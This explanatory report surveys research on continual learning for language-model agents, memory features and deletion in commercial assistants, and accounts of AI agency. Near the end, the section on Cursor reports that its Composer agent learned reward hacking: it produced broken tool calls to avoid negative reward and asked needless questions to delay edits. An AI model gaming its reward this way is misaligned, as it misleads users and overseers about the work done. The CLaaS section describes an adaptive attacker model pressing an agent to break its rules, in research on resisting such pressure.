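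Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that in-context learning, together with broad training, might be enough for most of the economic effects he expects. He described in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, he said, but a model can read the code into its context. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he considers longer windows a problem of engineering rather than research. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

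Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code already contains much of what a worker needs to know. By December 2025, he expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 but thought the human level might take another 5 to 10 years, according to a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejected the case for very long contexts. Patel argued that a cache cannot keep growing with every user's experience, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He added that a business deal or court case happens only once, so a developer cannot rerun it thousands of times as current training methods require. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the saxophone comparison and denied that AI could do whole jobs by passing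 notes between sessions.

Experiments can test two parts of this dispute: whether text from past tasks makes a model better at new ones, and whether training on the same experience helps more.

### Measuring gain over a stateless baseline

A rising score does not prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score may only show that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark published in June, deal with both problems by running each system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the stateless run it starts afresh each time. The gain on task t is the difference in reward:

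gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The tasks use different scoring scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1. The gain is 0.15, and the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

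The benchmark covers programming, database searches, epidemiology, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews in a database with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so learning the layout raises its reward. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

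The simplest method, replay, keeps the full history in the context. Asawa and colleagues compared it with a notepad that the model rewrites as it works and two dedicated memory systems, Mem0 and ACE. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE maintains a list of guidelines. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and summarises it when it grows too long.

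| Model | Method | Normalised gain (percent) | Cost per run (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Replay | 25.4 | 30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | 38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 | 18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Replay | 20.1 | 18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | 62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 | 13.30 |
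| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Replay | 6.2 | 15.20 |

Replay with Sonnet had the highest gain, and no memory system clearly beat replay. Mem0 tied with replay on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error overlap. ACE did much worse than replay and cost more than three times as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain replay outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is a slightly stronger claim than the table supports.

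A memory system selects what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. Asawa and colleagues found that the stored memories included false generalisations and outdated beliefs. For example, a note that "prices are in cents" would be right for electronics and wrong for everything else. A full transcript would still contain the query results that show the difference. This supports Patel's complaint about summaries.

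The agents using replay relied too much on recent tasks and often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues measured gain separately on the first task after each change in the environment, when only older knowledge could help. Replay with GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on these tasks. The notepad with Sonnet did best on them but was slower to take in new information. Even the best system had little gain in programming, epidemiology and poker. The benchmark did not test any method that updates weights, and its sequences of tens of tasks were short enough to suit a method that keeps everything.

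### Replay and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 17 November 2026) directly compared replay with weight updates. The study used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent fixed bugs in xarray, a Python library (22 tasks), organised files through simulated apps (21), took measurements in a text-based laboratory (22) and repaired faulty queries to a financial database (44). The tasks within an environment share a structure, such as the layout of the code, so experience with one can help with the next.

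The agent made 16 separate attempts at each new task with the same context and weights. It adapted only after the software had recorded how many attempts succeeded. It could then practise the same task in further rounds, which did not count toward the score. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a task the agent had not yet tried. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the tasks in each environment in five random orders.

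The experiments tested four forms of replay. Two kept only successful attempts, and two also kept failures. When the space for past attempts filled up, the software either dropped the oldest ones or stopped adding new ones.

They also tested two ways of training a small set of added weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its round:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − average reward

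If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the successful actions more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that round.

SDPO is a form of self-distillation, in which a version of the model that sees extra information, such as a successful attempt or the grader's comments, acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's predictions toward the teacher's. The four forms of replay, the two weight updates and their eight combinations make 14 adaptation mechanisms. The table gives success rates in percent for the best form of replay, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

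| Method | xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Replay alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Replay with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Replay with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

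Replay accounts for most of the improvement. Adding GRPO to it produced the highest mean of any mechanism, but the extra 2.2 points are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, and success on the file tasks fell. The evidence for combining GRPO with replay is stronger across all four forms of replay, because GRPO raised the mean for each. It helped most with a form that included failed attempts, adding 6.3 points on average and improving results in all 20 task sequences. SDPO helped with two forms of replay and hurt with the other two.

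### Why replay made agents skip checks

With replay, the agent also read less of the xarray code, almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation and looked around the laboratory less often. This is what one would expect from Amodei's argument, because the agent could find in its context what it would otherwise have had to look up again.

On the database tasks, however, the agent also increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. An old transcript can contain the names of the tables, but the agent has to run the new query to find out whether it works. Replay led to more correct submissions on these tasks, but also to more wrong ones.

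Adding GRPO restored many of the checks while keeping the savings on lookups. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill of 119 dollars among four people and request 29.75 dollars from each of the other three. In a sample attempt with replay alone, it asked for 31.25 dollars and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, it calculated the right share, read back its three requests and then submitted. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with replay and GRPO combined, compared with 10 with replay alone.

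Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the context encourages shortcuts and the reward corrects those that fail. They caution that they have not shown that the checks caused the extra successes. The electricity bill task supports this caution, because only 7 of the 16 successful attempts included a final check. They also tested only one model, and others could behave differently.

### A task on which weight updates won

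In June 2026, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) reported a clear advantage for weight updates in *CLaaS*. Their agent had to follow several complicated rules in its system prompt while a second model tried, over several messages, to make it break them. This attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent's model, Qwen3-8B, followed the rules in 54.3 percent of cases before the researchers introduced the attacker and in 27.2 percent afterwards.

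The agent was given 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20, and had one attempt at each. This ruled out GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same scenario, so Fallah and colleagues used three methods that can learn from a single attempt. Their system, CLaaS, stores recent transcripts, trains on each one repeatedly and loads the updated weights into the running server.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (percent) | Final success on all groups (percent) | Forgetting (points) |
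|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Not reported | 27.2 | Not reported |
| Examples in the context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

Forgetting is the agent's best score on an earlier group minus its final score on that group, averaged over groups. The final score includes scenarios the agent had already trained on, so the column for unseen groups is a better test of whether it learned something general. SDPO led by 33 points on unseen groups. Examples in the context gave no clear benefit, and the agent that used them also lost more of its earlier performance, so catastrophic forgetting was not the deciding weakness of weight updates in this test.

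### Which kinds of change need new weights

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues argue in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that the best method depends on how the world changes. They tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Two of the methods work through the prompt. ACE uses written guidelines, and GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the version that scores best. Most of the others train the weights, including SDFT, a form of self-distillation that pulls the model toward its own earlier predictions while it learns new material.

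| Kind of change | Test | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fields | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA improved quickly in finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology |
| Changed facts | Four monthly versions of Wikipedia | GRPO learned some changes without harming unchanged facts | GEPA learned the most changes but damaged other facts; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by about half |
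| Slow, noisy trends | Predicting share prices from company reports | SDFT reached about 62 percent on future years, from a start near 50 | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting future years |
| Changes the agent makes itself | Chains of actions in a Gmail test environment | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning both helped | Success was close to zero on ten-step chains |

SDFT keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, which helps when most of the new information is noise but hurts when a fact has really changed. GRPO can replace an outdated answer when the reward is reliable, but it also reinforces lucky guesses, such as when a share price rises for reasons unrelated to the company's report. Even on changed facts, GRPO scored only 1.6 points above the original model on average.

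Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change. Their results are convincing for rewritten prompts, which keep only a summary of earlier material, like the notepad in Asawa and colleagues' tests. They did not test replaying full transcripts or using a search tool. A product that looked up the current Wikipedia article could answer questions about a changed fact without relearning it. The Gmail results are also inconclusive, because ACE ran on a model with 32 billion weights, while fine-tuning used the smaller model and records from a stronger agent.

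### Frozen weights and stored rules

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tried to show that an agent with frozen weights can learn from the feedback it gets from ordinary work. They work for The Memory Company and used its product, Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their July 2026 study used 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In every version of the test, the agent could search about 700 policy documents.

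After each conversation, the model wrote a rule that linked a situation to an action, and Spark stored it for later searches. In one condition, the model was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, talking to a simulated customer whose wording varied.

Mistral Large's average success rate was 6.4 percent without memory, 10.3 percent with verdicts alone and 17.0 percent with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent with corrections. The improvement appeared after the first round. Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 tasks in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth.

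Spark may have only stored answers, since each task came back three times after the model had seen the solution. Tablan and colleagues counter that the rules describe situations, that the conversations varied and that each model also benefited from rules the other had written. The last point is weak evidence against this, because the second model faced the same 97 tasks and could have used stored answers just as well.

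The first round is a better test of whether the rules were general. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, its store held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet first-round success was about the same with and without memory. Tablan and colleagues think the tasks had too little in common for lessons to transfer, and say they did not test unfamiliar kinds of task. Their experiment shows that a frozen model can do better when a problem recurs, which is useful in customer service, but it does not show that the model gets better at the job in general.

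### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the agents had to learn. In most of Mirtaheri and colleagues' environments, the agent needed facts about its surroundings, and old transcripts contained them. In the CLaaS scenarios, the system prompt already contained the rules. The agent had to get better at following them under pressure, and examples of old attacks were of little use against an attacker that kept changing its approach. This explanation is untested, since nobody has run both sets of tasks with the same model and methods.

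The difference in tasks may also explain why SDPO was the best method against the attacker and the worst on Mirtaheri and colleagues' tasks. They suspect that a teacher with extra information has less need to explore, so the model learns to skip exploration too. Resisting an attacker requires little exploration, so skipping it would do less harm there.

The feedback also differed, because GRPO used 16 attempts at the same task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. A deployed agent cannot send 16 versions of a payment request and keep the one that works. CLaaS does not need multiple attempts at the same task, which makes it more relevant to Patel's point about events that happen only once. But it still needs a program that can reliably judge each attempt, and many jobs have no such program.

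All the direct comparisons used models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Larger models may make better use of long transcripts, which would favor replay, but they may also learn more from each update. Asawa and colleagues tested leading models but did not update their weights, so the five studies do not show which approach works better at that scale.

The context limit matters more as the sequence of tasks grows. On the 44 database tasks, the longest sequence in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, the best replay added only about 4 points and GRPO alone did slightly better, though the type of task could also explain these results. Six months of work would produce far more text than any of these agents had to handle. A longer context window might hold it, but in Yen and colleagues' tests leading models struggled to track changes across 512,000 tokens.

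### What a gain proves about learning

If the stateful run beats the stateless run by more than chance variation, this shows that something the system kept from earlier tasks improved its performance, because the runs differ only in what the system kept. This is good evidence of learning by the behavioral definition, whether or not any weights changed. With replay, the learning belongs to the whole system and not to the model. GRPO alone also beat the baseline, and that improvement is in the weights. When an agent uses both replay and GRPO, researchers can measure how much each contributes by testing the updated weights without the old attempts in the context.

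The size of a gain is weak evidence of what the system learned. If the same task comes back, a stored answer can raise the score as much as a general skill. Mirtaheri and colleagues' method avoids this problem by scoring each task before the agent adapts to it. A gain near zero is also ambiguous, since the effects of useful knowledge and outdated beliefs can cancel each other out.

A total gain also cannot show whether the system is still improving. Patel's argument is about continued improvement, like that of his editors, who kept getting better for months. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark learned most clearly in the sales-forecasting part, but its reward there had risen by the third task and stayed level after that.

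## What deployed products remember and when their models are retrained

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's assistants carry information between conversations by saving text outside the model and copying some of it into later prompts. Retraining is a separate process that produces new weights for all users, often weeks or months later, and some of these companies train on their customers' conversations. At least one company, the code-editor maker Cursor, retrains models on data from live use every few hours.

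### What the assistants save

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, introduced in April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, usually only when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". The notes went out of date and could contradict each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose notes mentioned both marathon training and a sprained ankle.

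In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and picks out useful details without being asked. The 2026 version also updates what it has saved. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that the user went there in July 2026. Like Anthropic's feature of the same name, dreaming rewrites stored text, not the model's weights.

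Claude used to summarise a user's chats in the background every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published in August 2026, it now writes short files during the conversation, each on one topic. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. It never saves some kinds of information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

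Gemini can use more sources. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers past chats and facts that users type into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember. Google's guide to a feature called Personal Intelligence explains that subscribers in the United States can also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history. These connections can give Gemini information about users that they never entered in Gemini themselves.

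Meta says that Meta AI saves a detail when a user asks it to or when it identifies the detail as relevant, and that it shares saved details across the user's linked accounts. In September 2026 the company launched a separate agent, Muse, which can book travel or fill in forms while its user is away. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta keeps the agent and the user's data together on a virtual machine, an isolated computer in its cloud that other users' agents cannot reach.

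Users can move some of this information between rival products by copying and pasting. Google's *Make the switch* gives users a prompt to enter into their old assistant, which writes a summary of their preferences. They paste the summary into Gemini, which saves it for later chats. This works between models with different weights because the memory is ordinary text.

### How a saved detail returns to the context

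OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks what equipment to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT writes a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular part based on the camera, housing and flashes the user has mentioned before.

This requires the product to select the right details. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when it predicts that the search will help. It may also use a remembered detail to word a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. OpenAI has not made public how ChatGPT determines relevance.

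For paying users, Claude combines its topic files with a search of past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls the search retrieval-augmented generation, the standard name for finding relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. The conversation shows the search and links to the chats it found.

ChatGPT and Gemini can also list sources below a reply. OpenAI warns that its list may leave out something that shaped the answer, and Google warns that Gemini sometimes shows the "Your saved info" label by mistake, so users cannot always tell whether a memory influenced a reply.

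### The companies' own tests of memory

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT could recall facts about a user, follow the user's preferences and account for the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores.

| Test | 2025 system (percent) | 2026 system (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 55.3 | 71.3 |
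| Staying accurate over time | 52.2 | 75.1 |

The Decoder reports an earlier score of 31.4 percent for preferences, apparently for the original saved notes. The improvement is large, but the 2026 system still failed about a quarter of the tests that depended on the passage of time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many questions OpenAI used or whether the same model answered them each year, so part of the gain could come from better models.

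Meta makes a similar claim for Muse Wonder, a newer model. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) defines "Active Memory" as the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations and bring back details relevant to the current task. Meta tested this ability on MemoryBench, which its own engineers designed. According to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*, each model receives a conversation of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, full of distractions and of details that update or contradict earlier ones. Another language model grades its answers. Muse Wonder scored higher than three rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta did not adapt its prompts or tools to those models.

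A Meta researcher said the aim was for the model to remember what matters for days, weeks and months. A good score on MemoryBench is weak evidence that a model can do this, because a conversation of 100,000 tokens fits in the context window of many current models. A model could do well by processing the text in a single call, even if the product had saved nothing.

### What deletion removes

Each system may hold several copies of the same fact, and deleting one does not always delete the others.

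| Product | What can remain after the user deletes a chat | What else the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory, and copies in files or connected apps | Delete the memory and the files, and disconnect the apps |
| Claude | The memory entries Claude wrote during the chat | Delete those entries in the settings |
| Gemini | The same information in a connected app | Disconnect the app |

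When a user deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, the original remark stays in the old chat, where a later search of the history could find it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but doesn't delete it from its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email or photo.

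Claude's new memory system is faster than the old one, but its topic files remain when the user deletes the chat that produced them. Under the old system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the daily summary, according to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's help page.

Some organisations limit how long Claude keeps chats, and the limit can also apply to memory. Claude then deletes any entry outside project memory that has not been updated within that time. A fact that is still true can therefore be deleted because nobody has had a reason to change it.

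Private modes prevent new memories but do not always prevent storage. Claude never adds an incognito chat to its memory or to the user's history. On business accounts, however, the organisation can export incognito chats, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days for safety purposes.

### How agents shorten a long task

An agent that works on one task for days can fill its context window within a single conversation. The software then has to shorten the transcript or move information into files.

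Simen Svale describes how the software company Sanity does this with its agent. A background process regularly rewrites the agent's log as a narrative of the work so far and a set of key facts. The target is to keep the context window 40 to 60 percent full. The process also rewrites its earlier summaries, so the account of the oldest work becomes more and more general. If each rewrite cut older material to a third of its length, three rewrites would leave the first day's work at 1/27 of its original length.

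A summary may drop details that a later action needs. The survey *Always-On Agents* points out that a summary can lose an exact identifier or date and still do well on a general test of recall. Suppose an agent reports a failed refund to a bank and gets a reference number. The summary "reported the failed refund to the bank" is enough to answer a question about what happened, but the agent cannot follow up without the number. Summaries can also lose the reasons for a decision, as in Patel's example of Claude Code undoing an improvement it had worked hard to make.

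Notes in files avoid repeated rewriting because the agent can save a reference number once and read it back exactly. But the agent has to recognise that the number is important when it first sees it, and open the right file later. Sanity's agent also has a research mode with access to the complete message history, but this helps only if something in the shortened context gives the agent a reason to look.

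Keeping an old summary can also do harm. *Always-On Agents* gives the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the search system ranks it higher.

### When conversations become training data

Memory settings and training settings are usually separate. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. A person can therefore have either memory or training on without the other.

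Meta says it uses people's interactions with its AI to improve the technology. Muse users can opt out of having their interactions used for training. On its Quest headsets, Meta stores transcripts of conversations with Meta AI by default, partly to train its AI services, but stores voice recordings for this purpose only if the user opts in.

Google ties memory and data use more closely together. Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on past chats and email, works only when a setting called Keep Activity is on. According to techyes' *Google gemini ai automatic memory privacy update*, a reposted news report, the same setting lets Google improve its services using a sample of the files and photos people upload. A subscriber who wants Personal Intelligence may therefore have to accept this use.

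A company that uses conversations to "improve" its service might train a model to predict their text, use users' reactions to decide which replies to reward, or only test a finished model on them. The first two uses would change the model's weights in very different ways, and testing alone would not change them. The companies do not explain on their help pages which conversations they select for which purpose, so a user who agrees to the setting cannot know whether a particular remark was used to train a model.

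### New models and what carries over

Meta's releases show how often a provider may replace its weights. Fortune (2026) reported the launch of Muse Spark, the model behind the first version of the Muse agent, on 8 April 2026 and covered Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) appeared on 2 September, the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced major models. The larger Muse Wonder followed in October. Version numbers do not reliably show what changed, because a developer can produce a new version by fine-tuning existing weights or by training new ones from scratch.

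A new model can start from weights other than those of the model it replaces. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When a developer changes its starting point like this, it can carry over what an earlier model learned from users only by other means, such as saved training data.

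The external store can be kept each time the model is replaced. Meta plans to switch the Muse agent from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder. Since a person's data are on the virtual machine, the new model should be able to read the notes made with the old one, though it may interpret them differently.

The store can also lose information while the weights stay the same. When Anthropic moved users to topic files, it acknowledged that Claude might seem to have forgotten something. Until 9 September 2026, users could export their old memory and paste the missing part back into a chat.

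### Cursor's training from live use

Cursor's code editor includes a model called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and Cursor reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. This gives the company a large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

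Cursor trains Tab on this record with a form of reinforcement learning called a policy gradient. The reward can teach the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one costs 1 point and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is above zero only if p is more than 25 percent. A model trained on these made-up rewards would learn not to show suggestions with less than a 25 percent chance of success.

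The calculation estimates how a small change to the current model's behavior would affect its reward, so it needs fresh data. Records of an older model's suggestions are less informative. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users before taking the next training step. It says that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main benefit would then be fewer unwanted suggestions.

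According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. User feedback is harder to interpret for an agent than for a single suggestion, because the agent may make many edits before the user reacts. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' behavior into rewards, trains the model and releases an update. The cycle can take as little as five hours.

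daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarises the results for Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. These are modest gains from a company describing its own product, but they come from real users instead of a simulation, which is what most laboratory studies of continual learning lack.

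Learning from live users also gave Composer new ways to earn rewards without doing the work. It learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid a negative reward, and to put off editing by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit that was never made. Patel's proposed worker, who learns on the job from ordinary experience, would have the same problem whenever the available signal was only roughly related to good work.

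Cursor's models learn from use even under the strict definition of learning as a change in the weights. Between updates, though, each checkpoint's weights stay fixed, like those of any other deployed model. The training also combines the reactions of many people, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion slightly changes the next checkpoint for everyone. To follow that programmer's own habits, the model would need a saved note or the text of the project.

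### What users believe these systems store

Lin cites studies in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one, and misunderstood what the different layers of memory store and reuse. In other studies, human-like interface features changed people's judgments of how accurate or risky a system was. Lin gives no figures for how common these misunderstandings are.

The products' documentation contradicts several things a reasonable person might assume:

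- **Deleting a chat deletes what the assistant learned from it.** In Claude, the memory entries remain. In ChatGPT, a saved memory may remain.
- **The memory page lists everything the assistant could use.** ChatGPT's summary is only an overview and can leave details out.
- **Turning off personalisation keeps a chat private.** When a user turns off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat, Google still saves the chat and may use it to personalise another.
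- **The assistant remembers everything.** ChatGPT keeps only some details, and Claude skips sensitive subjects unless the user allows them.

Lin criticises an American Psychological Association policy warning authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. The warning is sensible, but it treats storage as a single risk. An author deciding whether to paste in an unpublished manuscript needs to know where it will be stored, who can read it, how long it will be kept and whether the company trains on it.

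### One remark, several routes

Maria's remark that her sister is getting married on 14 June could affect the model's later behavior through any of these mechanisms, depending on the product and her settings.

| Route | When the remark can first matter | Whose replies it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The next message | Maria's, in the same thread |
| Compressed transcript | After the software shortens the thread, if the summary keeps the date | Maria's, in the same thread |
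| Claude's topic files | Her next conversation | Maria's |
| ChatGPT's dreaming | After the background process has read the chat | Maria's |
| Search of past chats | When a later question leads to a search that finds it | Maria's |
| Training a successor | When the new model comes out, if the developer used the chat | Potentially anyone's, though one remark is unlikely to leave a usable fact |
| Training like Cursor's | The next checkpoint, possibly within hours | Everyone's, but as a slight change in general behavior, not as a fact about the wedding |

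A correction would have to reach every place the date is stored. If the wedding moves to 21 June and Maria tells Claude, Claude can update the topic file, and her next conversation will start with the right date. A search of her old chats can still bring up 14 June, and the model then has to work out which date is newer. If a developer had already trained a model on the first conversation and the model had memorized the date, nothing Maria changed in her account would remove it from the weights.

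## Whether a model that keeps no state can be an agent

A model with frozen weights can act through tools in a loop, which is all engineers require of an agent. Philosophers usually require goals as well, and goals normally last longer than a single call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight for no more than 300 dollars. The assistant finds that the cheapest flight has sold out, compares the others and books one for 280 dollars. It seems to have pursued a goal over several steps, although the model kept no state between calls.

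### Three accounts of agency

On the interpretive account, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is the best way to predict what it does. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain this test in terms of information. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the system than a complete record of its physical parts, and a mind is such a pattern. Someone could in principle predict the booking by tracing billions of multiplications, but assuming that the assistant wants a flight for under 300 dollars is far quicker. The account does not mention memory, but a goal can be used to predict later steps only if something preserves it between steps.

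Representational accounts are concerned with a system's internal states. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who defend one, ask whether a language model has internal states that carry information about the world and help cause its output, and whether its behavior is stable enough to count as promoting goals. They are more confident that models meet the first condition than the second, and regard models' behavior in games as suggestive but not decisive. A model can have a representation in its weights, for example that Paris is in France, or form one anew in each call, for example that a flight has sold out.

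On a stricter account, an agent must learn from the results of its own actions. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, endorse something close to this when they write that "an immutable system is not agentic". If the learning must change the weights, almost no deployed model qualifies. But it is hard to see why the learning must last that long. A man with amnesia who finds his door stuck and climbs out of the window is acting as an agent, even if he forgets the door by evening. A more reasonable version requires only that the results of an action can affect what the agent does next in the same activity.

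| Account | Single call | Thread | Agent with an external store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Sometimes, if the reply is long enough to reveal a goal | Yes, if goals predict its behavior well | Yes, possibly across many threads |
| Representational | Representations: probably. Stable goals: doubtful | Yes, if its goals stay stable from call to call | Yes, if the stored goals reach the context |
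| Learning from its own actions | No, unless results come back during the call | Yes, while the thread lasts | Yes, if the store records results and later calls use them |
| Learning by changing weights | No | No | No |

On most of these accounts, then, the thread or the larger system is a better candidate for an agent than the model alone.

### The argument from statelessness

Perrier and Bennett argue that even these larger systems are not normal agents. Nobody can say that an agent plans or pursues goals, they argue, without first being able to say which agent it is. This requires four things:

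- **Identifiability.** An observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- **Continuity.** It stays the same agent during a session, while still being able to change.
- **Persistence.** It stays the same agent from one session to another, and small disturbances do not dissolve it.
- **Consistency.** Its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

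They think four features of language models threaten these conditions. The model is stateless, its output is partly random, and a small change in wording can change the output greatly. It also interacts with the world only through text, so descriptions of the agent and of its surroundings arrive in the same form, and a misleading sentence can alter either.

A single call has only one prompt and one reply, and nothing in them separates the agent from the model, the user's words or the situation the user describes. Resending the transcript makes the replies more coherent, but whether the agent persists then depends on how someone selects, shortens or rearranges the text. Perrier and Bennett regard an external store as just another source of context. If two agents used the same model and overlapping stores, it would be unclear whether they were two agents or two views of one.

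Perrier and Bennett address the objection that people and companies change too. They argue that a person persists regardless of how anyone describes her and that stable legal practices hold a company together, while a language model agent has neither source of stability. They suspect that making an agent more stable would also make it less versatile.

The comparison with companies weakens the argument from statelessness. If a company can persist through a stable practice, a thread could persist through software that reliably resends the whole transcript. The argument rules out only the model as the thing that persists. Randomness is not decisive either, because the model's probabilities for a given context stay fixed even when the chosen words vary.

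Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. If a trivial rephrasing made Maria's assistant ignore her budget, the goal of staying under 300 dollars would no longer predict what it does. Perrier and Bennett accept that the size of this problem is largely an empirical question.

### Commitments that are never present together

Perrier and Bennett (2026) argue in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that all of an agent's commitments may appear somewhere in its recent history without ever being present at the same moment. This could happen if the booking agent had three commitments and its software copied only one of them into the context at each step.

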